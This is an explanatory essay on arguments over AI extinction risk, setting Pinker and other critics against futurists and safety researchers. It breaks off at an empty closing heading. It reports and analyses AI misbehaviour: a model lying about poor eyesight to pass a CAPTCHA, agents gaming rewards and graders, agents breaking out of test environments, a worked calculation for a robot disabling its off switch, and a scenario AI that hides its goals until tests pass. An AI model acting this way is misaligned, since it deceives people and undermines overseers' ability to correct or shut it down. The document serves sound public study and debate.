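# Economists, writers and public intellectuals on AI extinction risk, and how futurists and researchers reply

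## What is the argument for AI catastrophe, and who disputes it from outside?

AI existential risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. Since 2023, many of the people who build the most advanced AI systems have publicly said they take it seriously. Many others think the idea is confused or overblown, and some of the best-known doubters work outside computing, in psychology, economics, fiction or journalism. The replies to these doubters come mainly from futurists and from AI safety researchers, who study how to keep such systems under control.

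### The argument in four premises

Writers divide the argument up in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task.
2. The goals those systems pursue may not be the goals their makers intended.
3. A system that capable, with the wrong goals, would be dangerous enough to kill everyone or take control for good.
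4. People may not solve this problem before such systems exist.

Conclusion: there is a real chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

The system in premise 1 is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues from the trend in AI progress that we should expect one. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he argues, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. An older argument suggests that superintelligence could arrive sooner. The computer scientist I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could then do the same. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

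The think-tank commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 2025) called superintelligence remote and found no evidence that AI agents could do research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement has held up poorly, since by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The objections to premise 1 that still have force concern what intelligence is and how much it can do. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, accepts that AI now helps to build AI but expects human bottlenecks to cancel much of the gain.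 The novelist Ted Chiang argued in the *New Yorker* in 2021 that computers will not make themselves smarter. Economists' growth models also bear on this premise because they estimate how much the extra ability would achieve and how soon.

Premise 2 is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing out goals line by line, and the reward can favour something they never had in mind. Brookings gives the example of an agent trained to earn points in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting them instead of trying to win the race. In another case, researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by hiring a person. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. These small failures are strong evidence that a system's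 behaviour can differ from its instructions, but they don't show whether the problem would persist in a far more capable system whose makers were looking for it. Brookings rejects the common objection that AI is a tool and does what people tell it, because the worry is that a tool will follow a badly specified order.

Premise 3 attracts the most ridicule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous its standard illustration, in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else, then fights anyone who might switch it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. The story is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Pinker calls most such scenarios "preposterous" and puts the paper-clip machine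 first among them. Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced a podcast interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Premise 3 loses most of its support if it does not and instrumental convergence also fails.

The last premise is about time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", a statement reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A year earlier, Brookings had thought there was still plenty of time. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, disputes the premise on different grounds. He argues that the worrying systems are one narrow type, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking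 tools and few checks on what they do. He writes that companies could stop building those tomorrow with almost no loss of revenue.

Several well-known objections do not challenge any of the four premises. Some economists argue against the conclusion, saying that if catastrophe were likely, interest rates and share prices would already reflect it. People who say that nobody can know are disputing the step from the premises to any particular probability. Those who call the warnings a sales pitch or a substitute religion are criticizing the people who give them. Others argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, which can be true even if the risk of extinction is real.

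One way to estimate the risk is to give each of the four premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply them. Four values of 56% come to about 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure for the next decade. For the result to fall below one in a thousand, the four have to average under 18%, or one of them has to be close to zero. So someone who calls the risk negligible has to think one premise almost certainly fails or seriously doubt all four. But the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that multiplying guesses can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. Premises 1 and 4 are clearly linked, because the faster AI improves, the less time anyone has to make it safe.

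### Who the outside commentators are

Outside commentators write publicly on AI existential risk but neither research AI nor study that risk professionally. Steven Pinker is the most prominent. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted one of his harshest passages in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and added, "my view is not far from his". In that passage, Pinker criticizes people who start from a couple of assumptions and then pile one dubious step on another. He is objecting to the argument as a whole rather than to any single step.

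The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over probabilities concedes too much, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Alex Wennerberg, 2026) cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more impressive and hides their more ordinary harms. The columnist M. G. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, objects that nobody knows what will happen, least of all the people making the predictions.

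| Commentator | Field | Date | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | Psychology | 2023, 2026 | Premises 1 and 3 |
| Tyler Cowen | Economics | 2023 | The chain as a whole |
| Ted Chiang | Fiction | 2021 | Premise 1 (self-improvement) |
| Cal Newport | Computer science | 2026 | Premises 1 and 4 |
| Philip Ball | Science writing | 2026 | No premise: the industry's framing |
| Emily Bender | Linguistics | 2026 | No premise: who counts as an expert |
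| Paris Marx | Technology criticism | 2026 | No premise: hype and distraction |
| M. G. Siegler | Technology column | 2026 | Confidence in the conclusion |
| Edwar Davila Montenegro | Physics | 2026 | The step from the premises to a date |

Only four of the nine dispute a particular premise or the chain of reasoning itself. The other five may still be right, but a reply that defends the premises will often fail to address them.

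### Who the futurists are

Futurists are people whose regular work is forecasting or analysing long-run technological change. The most visible now are forecasting groups, especially the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Others are scholars of existential risk, such as Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following century at one in ten. Foresight practitioners help governments and companies plan with scenarios, and have their own bodies, such as the Association of Professional Futurists and the Millennium Project. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired an expert panel that in 2025 urged the United Nations General Assembly to prepare for AI with general human-level ability.

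Not all futurists are alarmed about AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the far future for decades, argued at length in 2008 against the idea that a single AI would suddenly overtake the rest of the economy.

Some people are hard to place in either group. Alexander is a psychiatrist with a blog, which would make him an outsider, but he also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast. Newport is a computer scientist, but he is better known for books about work and attention than for research on AI. Hanson would count as an outside economist if he had not made the future his subject.

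### Five waves of commentary

Émile Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, almost everyone assumed humanity could not die out. Torres uses "existential mood" to mean what people in a given period take for granted about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, and how soon it could come. Commentary on AI has shifted that mood in bursts, each with its own trigger.

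In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had unsettled him. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he proposed abandoning some research.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set off the second wave in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking, writing that year with the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The AI researcher Andrew Ng supposedly answered in 2015 that worrying about this was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

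OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people who heard the argument the next spring could try an AI product for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google the same month to speak freely. Officials' interest then faded, and by the Paris summit in early 2025 they had moved on to other issues, according to Brookings.

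The fourth wave included a book and a scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, much of Soares's contribution was making Yudkowsky's polarising and very long-winded style readable for a popular audience.

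The scenario, "AI 2027", had come out that April. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors wrote it as a story in dated instalments and supported the dates with forecasts. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains each generation of AI agents to speed up work on the next. According to Brookings, the key premise is that by the end of 2025 agents are "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". By the autumn of 2027 the company's best system outdoes its human researchers, who find signs that it has goals of its own. The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control. In the other, it races a Chinese rival, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

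The fork illustrates premise 4, because the endings differ in whether people take the time to fix the problem. From the New World, a hostile newsletter, called the extinction ending "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". A story cannot establish how probable its events are, but it can be specific enough to be proved wrong, and the group keeps revising its dates in public. According to Wennerberg, the group expected in November 2026 that an AI able to match a lab's research staff would arrive during 2027.

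### The Coxon resignation

The fifth and largest wave began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old little known outside the field, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a press profile, he had come across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school.

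Coxon wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), describes Coxon's later posts on causes and remedies. In them, he argued that Anthropic understands the stakes but trusts nobody else to act responsibly, and so feels bound to reach superintelligence first. He suggested that a fix might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

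The thread contains little argument for the four premises. Coxon's main claim is about what insiders believe. He asserts premise 1 and gives the race between companies as a reason for premise 4, but he says almost nothing about why the systems would have bad goals or how those goals would lead to extinction.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. That period runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends with 2030. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On 13 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though a day earlier he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development without halting it. These statements are good evidence about what Anthropic's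 staff think and whether they have a plan, but the 10% figure is one person's estimate, and Hubinger did not show how he reached it.

Coxon's position was more qualified than the headlines suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares would vest, so he had nothing to gain from talking up its value. He still held a stake in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

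The first post had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) shows in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier warnings drew far fewer. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI over safety in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. The first post's total should still be read with care, because in a copy of the thread that appeared in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) on 10 September, the post with the words "kill us all" had 24.1 million views.

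Events earlier that year help explain why this story drew so much attention. Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg also points to public anger over data centres, which had turned into majority opposition that spring. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, which Lambert reads as ordinary media work by people who had no idea how far the story would go.

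Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the view count is not evidence for or against the four premises.

Politicians reacted within two days. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

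Commentators dispute the extinction claim to different degrees, and some who doubt it still want more attention paid to AI's dangers. Nathan Hamiel (2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. Lambert vouched for Coxon's sincerity and thought many lab employees shared his views, but he considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He did think AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or with biological agents were well worth debating. Newport found the insiders' talk "deranged" and doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. He still wanted Congress to act, because a badly supervised agent with hacking tools can do great harm without being highly intelligent.

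Journalists had a more practical complaint. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, wanted documents, named projects and specific incidents, and found none. Gizmodo was surprised by the attention given to "not-at-all breaking" news, since Coxon himself said he was revealing no secrets. The complaint is fair but limited, because documents could show that a company had been negligent but could hardly show whether a machine that does not yet exist would be dangerous.

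Others criticized the people Coxon had alarmed. Michael Lind (2026) compared their alarm to panic over Covid in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. Some critics called the warnings marketing, a charge Alexander (2026) rejects in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. On 20 September Alexander, tired of hearing such worries called paranoid, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker's refusal began an exchange of essays that lasted until the end of November, when Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

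## Would a more intelligent machine want power?

### Pinker's case against the robot tyrant

Pinker has been making the same objection to premise 3 for more than a decade. An early version appeared in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). The best-known version is in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage that *Popular Science* also ran as *We're told to fear robots*. He argues that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

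Pinker thinks people easily confuse intelligence with a desire for power because the two occur together in humans, the most intelligent creatures anyone has met. Humans evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, so their ability to reason comes with a liking for beating rivals and accumulating resources. Pinker regards this combination as an accident of one primate's history and argues that engineers need not build those desires into a machine. The result could as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, obliging creatures who barbecue themselves for human diners. He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle. In the Edge version, he found it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and with no wish to dominate anyone.

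Pinker's later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, draws on early computer science to make this point. Alan Turing explained how a machine could reason. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, explained how a machine could have a purpose by comparing the present state of the world with a target and acting to close the gap. A thermostat has a purpose in Wiener's sense but almost no intelligence. On Pinker's account, making a system more intelligent does not give it any particular purpose.

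The objection works well against the *Terminator* films, but it less clearly applies to what AI safety researchers believe, because their argument does not depend on a machine that enjoys ruling. In "AI 2027", the AI exterminates people because it finds them "too much of an impediment". Pinker quoted that phrase in November 2026 while defending the scepticism of his 2018 book.

### The paper-clip machine and the misread order

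Pinker knows that many researchers worry more about accidents than about malice, and he has a related objection for them. In their stories, an AI takes the goal it is given too literally. One AI is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. Another learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, is told to make people happy, and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The paper-clip machine is another example.

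Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting". They require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what an instruction means. He says a robot would pick up the maître d' when told to "Grab the waiter" only in a television comedy. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals.

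He was right about language. Today's models plainly understand what people mean, far better than the literal-minded machines in the old stories. His argument about testing relies on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it "building bridges." But Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about AI, was describing how AI engineering ought to work, and he complains that it doesn't work that way yet.

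### Goals and intelligence can come apart

Researchers begin their reply with what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a very intelligent system would not necessarily realise that making paper clips is silly and pursue art or human happiness instead. The review links the idea to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions.

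Pinker already accepts something very close to the orthogonality thesis when he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence." He uses this point to show that intelligence does not make a machine cruel, but it also implies that intelligence does not make a machine kind or concerned with what its makers wanted.

This weakens his point about misread orders. A highly capable machine would know that the people who asked for paper clips did not want to be turned into them. But if intelligence is separate from goals, the machine could know what people want without wanting it too. Biologists know that natural selection favoured having many surviving children, yet they use contraception. So the paper-clip story still works if the machine understands both the order and the intention behind it, but acts on a goal that training happened to give it.

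The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". In their view, a machine that outdoes people at everything would presumably be able to reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, maintains that the argument still holds. The natural answer to Müller and Cannon is that a machine needs some standard to judge whether to give up a goal. If it values only paper clips, giving them up will look like a mistake.

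Still, orthogonality is only a claim about which minds are possible. It leaves open which ones companies will build, and it gives no reason to expect that a machine with an odd goal would interfere with anyone.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence, an idea Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012, fills that gap. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says the idea appeals because someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its intermediate ones, provided the agent is minimally rational about how to achieve its goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes survival, resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better and perfecting technology. Bostrom wrote that even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would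 usually "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

Most items on the list are forms of power, but only in the sense of being able to get things done. Pinker's despots and alpha males want power over others and enjoy having it, while the kind of agent Bostrom describes might have no feelings about power.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as he puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The example assumes little, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. It fails 1% of the time for ordinary reasons such as spills, and there is a one in eleven chance that somebody switches it off on the way. The coffee arrives with probability 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.90 if the robot leaves the switch alone, and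 0.99 if it disables the switch.

A robot that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even without a fear of death, a desire for power or any opinion about the people it is thwarting. The goal hardly matters. If the task were posting a letter or curing a patient instead of getting coffee, disabling the switch would still score 10% higher.

The calculation does assume that the robot knows about the switch, can disable it cheaply, and counts nothing except the coffee. The last assumption is the weakest, and Pinker's remark about conflicting goals is really a challenge to it. Suppose the designers subtract 0.20 from the score whenever the robot tampers with the switch:

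| Choice | Chance of coffee | Score, coffee only | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Now the robot leaves the switch alone, and any penalty above 0.09 would have been enough. But the designers have to set the penalty at the right size. If the coffee were worth 100 points, disabling the switch would gain 9 points, and a penalty of 0.20 would make no difference. They also have to penalise the right actions, since a penalty for touching the switch wouldn't stop a robot from locking the door so that nobody can reach the switch.

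Russell prefers to make the robot unsure what its owner wants, so that it can learn from being switched off. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 and a 10% chance that doing so causes harm worth −20, perhaps because a child is in the way. It also trusts its owner to switch it off in the harmful case and only then. Disabling the switch then has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, against 0.9 for leaving it alone. The robot keeps the switch because it helps prevent a harm the robot is trying to avoid. This works only while the robot remains uncertain and believes that its owner's judgment is better than its own. Companies do not build today's language models this way.

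### Does convergence lead to catastrophe?

Wanting to keep a switch from being pressed is a long way from overthrowing humanity. Several philosophers accept that power is useful for most goals and deny that much follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the most careful version of the case by separating three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
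- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Bostrom's definition links the usefulness of power to its pursuit only with the word "implying". Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. These other values correspond to the penalty in the coffee example. Even among people who would be happy with a pay rise, fewer still would want to rule the world.

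Thorstad argues that a machine would have to be badly misaligned to cause a catastrophe. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but be harmless. A dangerous machine would give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighed their loss. He doubts that known training failures are evidence of misalignment this severe. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system that had no information about anything outside its game.

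Thorstad also tried one of Russell's stories on GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model available. In the story, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine itself in that position, and it suggested sensible research strategies. When he proposed giving people tumours, it refused, on the ground that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

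Thorstad is right that Bostrom's definition skips a step. Anyone who goes from "power is useful" to "AI will seize power" needs to argue for it. Thorstad's chat with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model knew which answer was acceptable, and he notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. He also cites work by the philosopher Simon Goldstein on how well language models understand morality, but Goldstein still worries about what AI systems will do. In a reply to their critics, he and two other philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, maintain that convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

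Others have tried to prove convergence mathematically. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the theorem that Thorstad examines most closely, which is meant to show that most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves a choice of three. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, the best will be one of those three 75% of the time. If staying on leaves a choice of 99, the figure rises to 99%.

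Even in the simple case, a quarter of the random goals favour being switched off. This fits an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who used decision theory to argue that random desires bias an agent toward certain choices without guaranteeing them. The bias could still matter a great deal if there were many powerful agents, or if one agent had a great many options. A larger problem is that companies do not pick goals at random. They train systems to be useful, which could make the bias weaker or stronger, and the theorem does not show which.

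There are exceptions even among ideal agents. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions one that rewrites its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. This agent gets more of what it wants by giving up one of the aims on Bostrom's list, that of keeping its goals unchanged.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that takeover stories tacitly assume AI systems are autonomous agents with unified goals or drives like ours. In his view, a model may produce deceptive text, but there is no creature behind it whose survival is at stake. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take nearly the opposite view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour and to pursue the wrong goals.

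Boudry's point about survival barely weakens the argument, because the coffee robot has no interest in surviving either. His doubt about unified goals is a stronger objection. The arithmetic works for a machine that maximises one fixed score, and a language model with many half-consistent habits may not resemble such a machine. But companies want agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles. The better companies get at building them, the more those agents will behave like the coffee robot, whatever their internal workings.

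### From misread orders to high scores

Pinker's joke about the waiter depends on a machine taking a verbal order too literally. Few researchers now expect trouble to start that way. They worry about training, which can go wrong as it did for the agent that circled for points in the racing game. Another agent earned reward for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked dry. It put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering the plants. Clearer instructions would not have prevented this, because the bucket did raise the score.

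Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, applied this worry to advanced models at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported his view that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

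Harder tasks can make the problem worse. Suppose honest work on some task passes the grader 70% of the time, and cheating passes whenever the grader fails to notice it. Training will then favour cheating unless the grader catches more than 30% of it. If the task is so hard that honest work passes only 20% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 80% of the cheating. The most valuable work for future systems is likely to be difficult, and people will also find it harder to check.

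Pinker contrasts brains that evolved with machines that engineers design. Training has features of both. Engineers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting motives, and training, like natural selection, keeps whatever succeeded. Pinker can fairly say that training does not favour a taste for domination as such, since no company rewards its models for killing rivals. But if acquiring extra resources or avoiding interruption raises scores, training can reinforce those habits without anyone intending it.

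AI agents sometimes broke rules in 2026 in ways that fit this account. In August, the independent evaluator METR concluded that the OpenAI agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects to using instrumental convergence to explain the attack and considers the concept too unclear to have predicted much. The criticism has some force, because a theory that fits every case of rule-breaking after the event explains little. Still, the agents did pursue an intermediate aim that their makers had not given them, as the coffee robot does. They showed no sign of trying to run the world, so the episode supports Thorstad's second claim far better than his third.

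Christiano's version of the worry also weakens the safeguard Pinker relied on in 2018, that engineers test a system before giving it control. If training has taught a model to do well on tests, it may pass because it is safe or only because it recognised the test. In the extinction ending of "AI 2027", the AI passes because it recognises the tests, and it waits to act until "it looks like alignment was solved". To distinguish the two cases, engineers would need tests that the model cannot recognise or some way to inspect its goals directly.

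## Is intelligence one quantity, and how much can it achieve?

A robot that resists being switched off is dangerous only if it is good at resisting. The argument gets that skill from Premise 1, that AI will come to exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Critics raise two independent objections. Some say "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, so nobody can say what a superintelligence would be. Others accept the phrase but think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because a mind can't learn most facts without experiments or change the world without physical resources.

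### Smarter at what?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the popular case against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He says there is no evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla can be ranked by intelligence. Each animal has a bundle of abilities, some strong and some weak. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly expects AI systems to be bundles too, better than people at some things and worse at others. He also thinks engineering trade-offs will stop any one machine from being best at everything. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

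The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published a more exact version of the argument, written by Pinker, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball play that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules, and is certainly stupid if the team is trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, that "general intelligence" is therefore meaningless, and that engineers will produce "better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, replied that the same player can work out what to do under both sets of rules and can also drive a car, so on his view general intelligence is whatever comes up with the plays.

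Writers were still objecting in late 2026 that intelligence is not a single quantity. The writer Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that two researchers collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. He argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

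The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one system can be smarter than another at everything. In baseball, a centre fielder needs different skills to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, but every professional centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Many pairs, such as a squirrel and a person, can't be ranked this way, but others clearly can. Superintelligence requires only a slightly looser version of this ranking, since it is defined as being better at "nearly every" task.

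Felten shows that the idea of a system that outdoes people at everything makes sense, but such a system might still be very unlikely. Its likelihood depends heavily on whether the abilities involved are linked. Suppose there are 20 important abilities and an AI has a 90% chance of surpassing people at each by some date. If the abilities are unrelated, the chance that it surpasses people at all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. If they are closely linked, the chance could be as high as 90%.

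### What a general factor shows

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, or *g*. It gives each person a single score, with the tests weighted so that the score accounts for as much of the difference between people as possible. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share it accounts for is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For ten tests, that share is 37% if the correlation is 0.3 and 91% if it is 0.9.

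Alexander uses this research to answer Pinker, who has himself written about *g* in humans. Researchers have found a similar factor among rats, and comparisons between species of primates and birds also fit the common-sense view that some animals are smarter than others. Alexander suggests that the number of neurons may explain much of these differences. He says AI follows the same pattern, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. A general factor is compatible with Kelly's squirrel example, because it leaves some variation unexplained, so a species can still be unusually good at one thing.

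But a general factor does not prove that there is a single ability behind it. Pinker accepts that *g* is real and compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. If the mind has 100 small mechanisms that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 mechanisms and have a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests produce a general factor that accounts for 55% of the variation, though nothing in the mind corresponds to it. Hanania, a political commentator, suggested to Pinker in their correspondence about AI that bad objections to *g* had primed people to imagine intelligence as a single scale running through animals and machines.

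Alexander's evidence about AI has another weakness, because comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 does not separate general ability from the passage of time. Car brakes and car radios both improved between 1970 and 2020, so their quality is correlated, but better brakes do not improve the radio. AI companies have given each generation of models more computing power, data and attention, which could improve unrelated skills together. Skills that improved without anyone training for them are better evidence of a real link between skills.

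For forecasting, though, why AI models improve at many tasks together matters less than whether they will continue to. A car with more horsepower usually goes faster, whatever kind of engine it has. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, Alexander can also be right that the next model will be better at nearly everything.

### What Pinker expected, and what happened

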